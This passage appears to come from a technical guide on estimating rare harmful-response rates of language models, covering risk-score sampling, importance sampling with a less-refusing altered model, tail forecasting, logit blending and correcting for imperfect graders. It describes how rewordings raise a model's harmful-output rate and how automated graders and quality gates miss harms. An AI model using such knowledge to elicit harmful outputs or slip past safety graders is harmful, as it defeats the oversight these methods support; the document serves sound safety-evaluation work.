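Here $N$ is the number of prompts in the log, and $y_i$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. A prompt that would produce a harmful response enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts as $1/\pi_i$ failures, so on average it counts as one. This makes the estimate unbiased however poor the risk score is, as long as every prompt has some chance of selection. If the developer never tests low-scoring prompts, it will miss the five failures among them, and weighting cannot correct for the omission.

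The same weights make the estimate sensitive to a single failure. In 97.5% of repetitions, the sample contains none of the five low-scoring failures, and the estimate is about 45 per million, 10% too low. In nearly all the others it contains one, which counts as 198 and raises the estimate to about 243 per million, almost five times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare high results balance the many slightly low ones, so discarding the failure as a fluke would bias it downward. The developer should first check the grading, though, since a false alarm on a low-scoring prompt also counts as 198 failures.

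If the tester selects prompts independently, the variance of the estimated number of failures is the sum of $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$ over the prompts that would fail, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting prompt $i$. The high-scoring group contributes 45 × 1 and the low-scoring group 5 × 197, for a total of 1,030. The low-scoring group accounts for 96% of this variance but only 10% of the failures. A simple random sample of the same size has a variance of 50 × 99 = 4,950, so using the score cuts the variance by 79%.

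That gain depends on how many of the failures have high scores. If the high-scoring group contained 25 of the 50 failures, the variance would be 25 × 1 + 25 × 197 = 4,950, the same as for the simple random sample. With fewer than 25, using the score would make the estimate less precise.

Testing risky prompts more often also doesn't give a stricter upper limit. If all 5,000 low-scoring tests are clean, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate among low-scoring prompts is 6 in 10,000. That allows up to about 590 failures in the log, compared with 300 after 10,000 clean tests on a simple random sample.

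### Daily measurements at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views going to content that breaks a given policy. Existing safety models supply the risk scores, and a language model that can read images labels the sampled items.

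The sampler picks items in proportion to

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views that item $j$ received that day, $s_j$ is its risk score and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the score affects selection. The small constant $\varepsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection. Items too new to have a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median.

In the version that the researchers set out in most detail, the sampler can draw the same item twice. They therefore use the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, a close relative of Horvitz–Thompson that divides by an item's chance of selection in each draw. With $\gamma = 1$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the views cancel and the estimate reduces to

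$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i y_i/s_i}{\sum_i 1/s_i}$$

so each label counts in inverse proportion to the item's risk score. An item with a score of 0.01 counts 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

In three policy areas, the same number of labels yielded 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, and finding more violations doesn't always make an estimate more precise. The researchers showed the difference by simulating 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which broke the policy, and drawing samples of 10,000.

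| $\gamma$ | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval, compared with $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 times |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times |

Moving from $\gamma = 0$ to $\gamma = 1$ narrowed the interval by about 46%, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. At $\gamma = 4$, the sample contained ten times as many violations as at $\gamma = 1$, but a few low-scoring items dominated every estimate. With $\gamma = 4$ and the simulation's $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, an item with a score of 0.01 counts about 62,000 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. The effective sample size, by Kish's measure, fell to about 1% of the actual sample size. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that finds enough violations.

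They also simulated a risk score that becomes less accurate over time. The bias stayed below 0.3%, but the interval widened by 27% with a moderately degraded score and by 63% with a badly degraded one. Kish's measure hardly changed, so a tester who monitored only that would have missed the problem. The number of violations in the sample was a better warning sign.

The same prompt may produce a harmful response on one try and not the next, whereas a pinned image's policy status is fixed. The Pinterest results therefore show how to handle rare inputs but not rare responses. The simulated violation rate was also 100 times the assistant's harm rate in English.

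Williams and colleagues propose the same approach for OpenAI's deployment simulations but have not tested it. They point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance that it does is about 10%). Suppose the log holds a billion conversations, 100 of which would produce the failure, and the highest-scoring 1% include 90 of those. Testing a million conversations drawn at random from that 1% would find about nine.

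Oversampling requires a score that works for a failure that nobody may have seen before. Williams and colleagues warn that oversampling cannot find failures that arise only from a model's new abilities if the old conversations don't bring out those abilities.

### Drawing responses from an altered model

Choosing prompts well doesn't help much when even a risky prompt fails once in 10,000 tries. Importance sampling over responses makes such failures common by having a different model write the responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a version of the tested model altered so that it refuses less often. For each response $x_j$ from the altered version, the tester calculates how likely each model was to write exactly those words:

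$$\hat q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_j)}{A(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

Here $P(x_j)$ is the response's probability under the original model, $A(x_j)$ is its probability under the altered one, $h(x_j)$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of responses.

Suppose a prompt has only one possible harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered version then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses from the altered version will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. In 500 tries, the original model would give no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

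Real prompts have very many possible responses, and the responses' weights vary enormously. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the models multiply. If one model gives each token a probability 2% higher than the other does, the ratio of their probabilities for a 500-token response is about 20,000.

A more heavily altered model produces more harmful answers but also differs more from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. The researchers therefore blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. They used a tenth of the queries to find the settings that should give the lowest variance. For every model tested, the chosen version had the smallest error of those they compared.

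### How far the checks go

The researchers checked the method on five open models with the 313 harmful queries they had used for repeated sampling. Most estimates from 1,000 responses per query were close to the failure rate in 10,000 responses drawn directly from the original model. Overall, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

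They also tested ordinary questions, 20 that might prompt sycophancy and 20 that might prompt invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling on these questions at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

The check is weakest for the rarest failures. If 10,000 direct responses include one harmful answer, the two-sided 95% interval for the true rate is about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also excluded queries with no harmful answer in 10,000 direct responses. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore had only a 10% chance of entering the comparison, and if it did, its directly sampled rate was at least 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

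The estimate is unbiased only if the altered model has some chance of writing every response that the original could write. Blending ensures this, but too small a chance causes the same problem as a low inclusion probability. Suppose the original's rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from two kinds of harmful answer.

| Kind of answer | Original's rate | Altered version's rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00004 |
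| Subtle | 8 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |

In 95% of repetitions, 500 responses from the altered version will contain no subtle answer, and the estimate will be about a fifth of the true rate. The estimate will also look precise because it is based on about 250 harmful answers. In most of the remaining repetitions, one subtle answer will raise the estimate to about 16 times the true rate.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use it on commercial models. The experiments covered single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. They used small sets of questions, chosen because failures on them were common enough to check, so the results may not carry over to everyday prompts.

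### Why one prompt is not a stratum

An accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the failure rate of similar prompts. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

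Direct sampling confirmed that wording mattered. When Llama 3.1 8B responded to each query 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of their worst rewordings. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect of a typical one, but real users will phrase a request in far more than 25 ways.

Estimating the rate for a whole stratum requires many prompts, and importance sampling does not reduce the variation between them. With one ordinary response to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the estimated rate is $p(1-p)/n$. Even if the tester knew each prompt's elicitation probability exactly, the variance would still be $\rho\,p(1-p)/n$, where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation. For a given set of prompts, importance sampling can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 if $\rho$ is 0.3 and 1,000 if $\rho$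 is 0.001.

At 500 per prompt, the developer's budget of 30,000 responses would cover only 60 prompts, so the method suits a short list of critical requests better than a stratum like everyday English. A developer could also combine the two kinds of sampling by choosing prompts according to their risk scores, estimating each one's elicitation probability by importance sampling, and dividing the estimate by the prompt's inclusion probability.

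### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate risks that are too rare to appear in a test by extrapolating from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each elicitation probability $q$ into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log q)$$

which rises with $q$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

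$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to a larger $n$. Converting the score back gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts, $q = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

On this line, the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-5}$. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ reduce it to 4.17 and then 3.47, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should elicit the behavior about once in 3,000 tries.

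The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. Doubling the value at one in 1,000 would quadruple the forecast for 100,000 prompts. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their versions without safety training, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

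The new method's forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The simpler comparison method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

One study forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 prompts. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude and still fell far short of the billions of queries a deployed model may answer.

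Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any response that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

Importance sampling could estimate elicitation probabilities for the full range of harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used its estimates for 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But the random split almost certainly put rewordings of the same query in both parts, which would have made the task easier than predicting new requests.

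Jones and colleagues always drew their test prompts from the same source as the prompts they made forecasts about. They did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when the prompts change, although real users may adapt to a new model and attackers certainly will.

### Extrapolating from blended models

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate across models instead of prompts. They blend the tested model with a variant that refuses less often, in proportions set by a number $\alpha$ that runs from 0 for the variant to 1 for the original. The blend averages the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

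$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha \cdot \text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{logits}_{\text{variant}}$$

They found that once the harmful response rate falls below 50%, its logarithm declines roughly linearly as $\alpha$ increases. The tester can therefore measure the rate in blends that fail often and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$. If a blend with $\alpha = 0.6$ fails 10% of the time and one with $\alpha = 0.7$ fails 1% of the time, the original should fail about once in 100,000 tries.

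With 100 responses per blend, a rate of 1% is a single failure. A second failure at $\alpha = 0.7$ would double the measured rate there and make the line less steep, raising the forecast 16-fold, to 1 in 6,250. The procedure also stops at the first blend with no failures, because zero has no logarithm. Keeping only blends with at least one failure probably makes some forecasts too high.

The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful prompts that had produced no harmful response in 100 tries. The task was to tell which of these prompts would produce at least one harmful response in 100,000 tries. The new method ranked the prompts as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses.

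A good ranking doesn't mean that the rates are accurate, since the ranking would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low. Pernice and Aranguri also report better results than with importance sampling, but they drew the importance-sampling responses from the unblended variant, whereas *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* chose its altered model to keep the variance low. Their comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

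Unlike importance sampling, this procedure doesn't require the tester to calculate the probability of each response, so it could also measure how often a blended model fails in a long conversation or a complete task. Pernice and Aranguri suggest this use but have not tested it, and they warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

### Guarantees and estimates

These methods differ in what they can establish, even when they all produce a figure such as 1 in 100,000.

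| Method | Result | Can it give a guaranteed upper limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Estimate and exact bound | Yes, but no lower than about $3/n$ |
| Sampling prompts by risk score | Unbiased estimate | Yes, but low-scoring prompts keep it loose |
| Importance sampling over responses | Unbiased estimate | Only with an assumption about every harmful response |
| Forecasting from the worst prompts | Estimate from a fitted tail | No |
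| Extrapolating from blended models | Estimate from a fitted line | No |

Importance sampling would require assuming that the altered model is more likely than the original to write each possible harmful response, by at least some known factor. If that factor were 100, the altered model's harm rate would be at least 100 times the original's, so showing that the altered model fails less than 1% of the time would show that the original fails less than once in 10,000 times. But nobody can check the assumption for every possible harmful response, and the subtle answers in the example above would violate it.

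A line fitted to common failures can give the wrong rate for rare ones however much data the tester collects, because the trend may change where failures are rare. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, converges on the true rate as the data increase. The interval around a forecast from the fitted line usually accounts for noise in the fitted points but not for a change in the trend beyond them.

A lower limit on the harm rate is easier to guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* searches for harmful responses to a prompt and adds up the model's exact probability of writing each one. If the grader is right, the true harm rate is at least that total. Unlike a confidence bound, this limit can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample, and it never falls as the search continues.

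In one test of Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated 1,000 tokens showed that the harm rate for a dangerous request was at least 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures and gave an upper limit of 5%. A lower limit can prove that a model sometimes fails, but a small value isn't evidence that the model is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses.

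Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses a model will give to each prompt before the first unsafe one. They then calibrate these predictions on a separate set of prompts to guarantee that, for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than predicted. The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor, but the new prompts must come from the same source as the calibration prompts.

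The guarantee also weakens when some results carry large weights. The tester can't sample every prompt long enough to check its prediction, so each checked prompt is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being sampled that long. With 10,000 calibration prompts, a maximum weight of 10 and a 5% chance that the calibration fails, the formula of Davidov and colleagues reduces the guaranteed share from 90% to about 65%. With a maximum weight of 2, the share falls to about 84%.

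Even with a full 90% guarantee, the harm rate in a stratum could be as high as 10%, because the other 10% of prompts could all fail on the first response. The method is more useful for deciding which prompts need extra safeguards than for estimating harm rates.

### Using the methods within a stratum

A risk score that works in English may fail in other languages. The moderation model that was barely better than chance at ranking hateful romanised Hindi would be a poor guide to risky prompts in that language. If 90% of English failures have high scores but only 40% of failures in a low-resource language do, the equal split in the example above would cut the variance by 79% in English and raise it by about 20% in the other language. The developer should therefore set the score ranges separately in each stratum and, where the score is unproven, give low-scoring prompts a larger share of the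 tests.

Altered models can also behave differently from one stratum to another. In the study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, small models usually retained in those languages less than a tenth of the internal signal that separates harmful from safe prompts in English. An alteration developed on English examples might therefore barely change how a model responds in Hausa. The altered model would then fail in Hausa about as rarely as the original, and importance sampling would save few tests.

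The estimate can be more misleading if the altered model answers Hausa prompts in English while the original's harmful answers are in Hausa. The altered model would produce plenty of harmful text but almost none of the kind the original writes, so the estimate would usually be far too low. To detect this, the developer can choose some Hausa prompts on which the original fails about once in 100 tries and compare the estimate with the failure rate in several thousand responses sampled directly from the original.

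Extrapolation needs a separate fit in each stratum. If the developer pooled all languages, the ten worst prompts might all be in Hausa, and the line through them couldn't be used to estimate the rate for English. Separate fits require many responses, since measuring 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each takes 100,000 responses per stratum. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this number by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst. The developer can check the method within a stratum by fitting the line to 100 prompts and seeing how well it predicts the worst of the next 1,000.

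Importance sampling is more attractive for a small stratum with severe harms, such as messages with signs of psychosis, where prompts are so scarce that the developer has to reuse them anyway. If the developer draws 500 responses to each of 60 conversations, the result describes those 60 conversations, and it applies to the whole stratum only if they are a random sample of it.

Agents are harder to test this way because a task can involve many responses. If both models work in the same environment, the probabilities of the environment's replies cancel out, and the weight is the product of the ratios for the model's outputs. But each step adds another ratio to the product, so the weights can become so uneven that a single run determines the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the formula for multi-turn conversations but leaves testing it to future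 work.

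## Correcting for errors in grading

The estimates and bounds so far have treated every verdict on a response as correct. For rare harms, even an excellent grader can make more mistakes than there are harmful responses to find. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 99.9%, the grader flags

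$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.00109$$

of all responses, or about 1.09 in 1,000. Harmful responses account for only 0.00009 of this, so about 8% of the flags are real. A developer who reported the flag rate as the harm rate would overstate it elevenfold.

A grader's agreement with people, the usual measure of its quality, doesn't reveal this problem. This grader is correct on 99.9% of responses, but a grader that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.99%.

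### Zero flags are not zero harms

People can correct false alarms by checking the flagged responses. In 30,000 responses, the grader above would raise about 33 flags, which one person could read in an afternoon. A missed harm is worse for a safety claim because it lowers the measured harm rate and sits among the nearly 30,000 unflagged responses that nobody checks.

If a grader with sensitivity $\text{Se}$ flags nothing in $n$ tests, the zero-failure bound applies only to harms that the grader would catch. The bound on all harms is about

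$$\frac{3}{n \times \text{Se}}$$

With 30,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 10,000 for a perfect grader and 1 in 5,000 for one that catches half of the harmful responses.

The grader's sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose the developer mixes 20 responses known to be harmful into the test, and the grader catches all 20. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for the sensitivity and another 2.5% for the flag count, the sensitivity is at least 83% and the limit rises to 1 in 6,800. If the grader catches only 10 of the 20, the limit is 1 in 2,200. Both limits assume that the 20 added responses are as hard to recognise as the other harmful responses in the test, which is doubtful if the developer wrote them to be obviously harmful.

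A grader can also record a problem that never gets reported. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied one company's assistant for ordering food and drink. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate failed none, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and was not connected to the grader's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate passed all of them, although the grader had noted suspected bugs in 125. A developer should therefore test the whole pipeline with planted failures, including the step that turns verdicts into a published count.

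### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. If $F$ is the share of responses flagged, $p$ the true harm rate and $\text{Sp}$ the specificity, then

$$F = \text{Se}\,p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$\hat p = \frac{F + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for language models used as graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a rule for choosing the calibration labels, which are the human verdicts used to measure the grader's errors.

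In the example, the formula corrects a flag rate of 0.00109 to the true rate of 0.0001. It subtracts a false-alarm rate of 0.001 from a number barely larger, so a small error in the assumed specificity causes a large error in the result. If the developer assumes a specificity of 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate is 0.00066, more than six times the true rate, and if they assume 99.89%, it is negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the result by an eighth.

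Measuring the specificity precisely enough is impractical at this harm rate. People would have to grade about 400,000 harmless responses to estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.00005, which is half the harm rate. If they instead graded 400,000 random responses and ignored the model's verdicts, they could estimate the harm rate directly with a standard error of 0.000016.

Even if a developer knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms among 30,000 responses would give the corrected rate a standard error of 0.00021, twice the true rate, and make it negative in 29% of repetitions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which is reasonable for a point estimate but would seriously mislead a reader who took the zero as evidence of safety. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*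 (2026), three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from three labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the denominator, Youden's $J$, before trusting a corrected figure, because the variance of the correction grows as $1/J^2$. This is good advice for common outcomes, but here the correction is useless even though $J$ is high, at 0.899.

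In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the same relation into a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit into a flag rate, then make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty about the grader's errors. They also derive the condition under which this test beats one that uses only the human labels. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a limit of 2 in 10,000 and 90% sensitivity, the condition requires fewer than one false alarm in about 22,000 harmless responses. The grader in the example raises 22 in the same number. Their own illustration uses a limit of 25%, at which ordinary graders can meet the condition.

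### Two-phase grading

It is better to have people check the grading model's verdicts in the sample itself. In two-phase grading, a model grades every response, then people check a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones. The tester weights each human verdict by the inverse of the response's chance of selection, as in Horvitz–Thompson estimation. If the human verdicts are correct, the estimate is unbiased regardless of the model's sensitivity and specificity.

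Suppose model grading is cheap enough to apply to a million logged responses, and the developer spends the budget of 30,000 on human checks.

| Group | Responses | Harmful | Human checks | Each confirmed harm counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,090 | 90 | 1,090 | 1 |
| Unflagged | 998,910 | 10 | 28,910 | 35 |

The human graders find all 90 flagged harms. In 75% of repetitions they find none of the ten unflagged harms, and the estimate is 90 per million. In most of the other repetitions they find one, and the estimate is 125 per million. The standard error is 21 per million, compared with 58 per million if they graded 30,000 randomly chosen responses, so the variance is 87% lower.

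The weight of 35 magnifies the checkers' mistakes on unflagged responses. If they wrongly label one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, they will add about three false harms to the unflagged group, which raises the estimate by 100 per million and doubles it. A second checker should independently review every response in that group that the first judged harmful. The checkers should not see the model's verdict, which could sway them, and they should receive flagged and unflagged responses mixed together.

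### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines many machine verdicts with a few human ones, but uses the machine verdicts to adjust the human average. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, introduced a version that adjusts the average separately in each stratum.

1. Divide the population into strata in advance, with known usage weights $W_h$.
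2. In each stratum, have the model grade a large random sample of $N_h$ responses.
3. Have both people and the model grade a smaller random sample of $n_h$ responses.
4. Compare the model's average on the two samples, and move the human average by a fraction $\lambda_h$ of the difference.
5. Add up the strata by usage weight.

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\left[\bar y_h + \lambda_h\left(\bar g_h^{\,\text{large}} - \bar g_h^{\,\text{small}}\right)\right]$$

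Here $\bar y_h$ is the share that people judged harmful, and the two $\bar g_h$ are the shares that the model flagged. Suppose people find harm in 2% of the small sample, and the model flags 3.5% of the small sample and 3% of the large one. The small sample was probably slightly more harmful than average, so the estimate should be lower than 2%. It is 1.5% with $\lambda_h = 1$ and 1.75% with $\lambda_h = 0.5$.

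The choice of $\lambda_h$ affects the precision. Its variance-minimising value is

$$\lambda_h = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,g)}{(1+n_h/N_h)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

which is close to zero when the model's verdicts carry little information about the human ones. The variance of the whole estimate is

$$\sum_h W_h^2\left[\frac{\lambda_h^2\,\mathrm{Var}_h(g)}{N_h} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_h(y-\lambda_h g)}{n_h}\right]$$

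so the best division of human checks is in proportion to $W_h$ times the standard deviation of $y - \lambda_h g$. This is Neyman allocation applied to the grader's errors. A stratum gets more human checks where the grader is less reliable.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method with ten strata based on the grader's scores. On Seahorse, a collection of summaries in several languages, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow an interval as 600 would have given without the grader. On each of three datasets, stratified PPI narrowed the interval by up to ten percentage points more than unstratified PPI did.

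None of those datasets concerned rare outcomes. Nearly all the flags from the grader at the start of this section are false alarms, so plain PPI with $\lambda = 1$ would have ten times the variance of an estimate that ignores the grader. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.08, which gives a variance only 7% lower than that of the estimate without the grader.

### How many human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning. Let $n^*$ be the number of human reviews that would be enough without a model, and $\rho$ the correlation between human and model verdicts. (This is a different correlation from the one between responses to the same prompt.) If the model grades $N$ responses, the number of human reviews needed is

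$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

For $n^* = 200$ and $\rho^2 = 0.7$, having a model grade 2,000 responses reduces the number of human reviews needed to 65. Having it grade more would save few further reviews, because $n$ cannot fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. For the rare harm, $\rho^2$ is 0.07, so at least 93% of the human reviews would still be needed however many responses the model graded.

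Kim also gives an example with two equally large strata, where $\rho^2$ is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The most efficient design needs 33 reviews in the first and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. A poor allocation that puts 150 reviews in the first stratum needs 195 in total for the same precision. But that comparison overstates the benefit of stratification, because reviewing both strata at the same rate would take about 102. The largest saving Kim reports over a uniform rate is 12.9%, when $\rho^2$ is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other.

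So most of the benefit of a cheap grader must come from choosing which responses people read. In Liu and colleagues' preference data, correcting the human average with the grader's scores cut the mean squared error by 5 to 38% when sampling was not stratified by score. When they sampled within ten score ranges, even the best possible linear correction cut it by only a further 1.00 to 5.27%, because the sampling had already used most of the information in the scores. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a weighted average of the human labels, without correction.

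For rare harms, the advice to sample proportionally needs changing. In the two-phase example, proportional sampling would have people check only about 33 of the 1,090 flagged responses. Checking all of them accounts for most of the 87% reduction in variance, while the best correction without any change in sampling reduces variance by 7%.

### A grader validated only in English

Testers often measure a grader's errors once and apply the result everywhere. Fiedler shows that this can fail on exam questions. One grader, Gemma 4 31B, had a $J$ of 0.64 for one model's mathematics answers and 0.67 for another's, close enough for the two models to share a calibration. On biology, its $J$ was 0.18 and 0.53 for the same two models. A comparison that uses a shared calibration can favour the worse model with high reported confidence.

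Fiedler has no data on languages, but the joint test by government institutes found that a grader's disagreement with people varied widely across ten languages. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages is 1,000 per million, and the assistant's grader catches 45% of harmful responses in those languages and 90% in English. After people remove the false alarms, the confirmed rate in the low-resource languages is 450 per million. Dividing by the English sensitivity gives 500, half the true rate. Lower specificity in the low-resource languages causes an overestimate instead. If the sensitivity is 90% everywhere but the false-alarm rate is 0.3% in those languages and 0.1% in English, a Rogan–Gladen correction with the English figures gives 3,200 per million.

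Each stratum and each new model therefore needs its own human checks, since a grader that detected the old model's failures may miss the new one's. Suppose the grader labels 200,000 responses in each of the assistant's language strata. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate 0.1% in the first two, but 50% and 0.5% in the low-resource languages. People check every flagged response, about 1,530 in all, and divide the remaining checks among the strata by Neyman allocation, based on the harms the grader misses.

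| Stratum | Flagged, all checked | Harms missed | Unflagged responses checked | Missed harms found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 209 | 1 | 15,050 | 0.08 |
| Other well-resourced | 218 | 2 | 3,990 | 0.04 |
| Low-resource | 1,099 | 100 | 9,430 | 4.7 |

The low-resource languages account for a twentieth of the use but get a third of the checks on unflagged responses. The standard error of the overall rate is about 24 per million, half of what 30,000 human-graded responses would give under Neyman allocation without the model.

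The developer won't know the number of missed harms in advance and has to guess it from an earlier model or from planted examples written by native speakers. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the guess for a stratum were zero, none of its unflagged responses would be checked, so each stratum needs a minimum number of checks. If the developer checks 2,995 unflagged responses in a stratum and finds no harm, it can say that the grader misses harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the responses it passes there.

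### When the intervals fail

The usual intervals for these methods, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which it isn't when there are few confirmed harms. If people confirm no harms in a stratum, $\lambda_h$ is zero and the formula, like the ordinary stratified formula, gives that stratum a standard error of zero.

Having only a few confirmed harms is hardly better. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. That rate is about 15 times the assistant's overall harm rate. When the tester could label 2.5% of the transactions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time under uniform sampling, with or without PPI. Under three methods that used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label, the intervals contained the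 true rate only 63.4%, 64.6% and 82.0% of the time.

The likely cause is that the model gave 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the guided methods seldom sampled them. A sample without these cases underestimates the fraud rate. It also underestimates the standard error, because each case would have carried a large weight. Missed harms among the assistant's unflagged responses would have the same effect.

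Coverage can also be low for common outcomes. Liu and colleagues found it as low as 85.5% with 100 labels and no pilot, because some strata had very few labels. When a pilot decided the allocation, the estimated variances were right on average, but the typical one was only 55 to 75% of the true value. Simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also suggest that plain PPI intervals can be too narrow when labels are scarce. Fisch and colleagues prove guarantees that hold only as the samples become large. For rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds.

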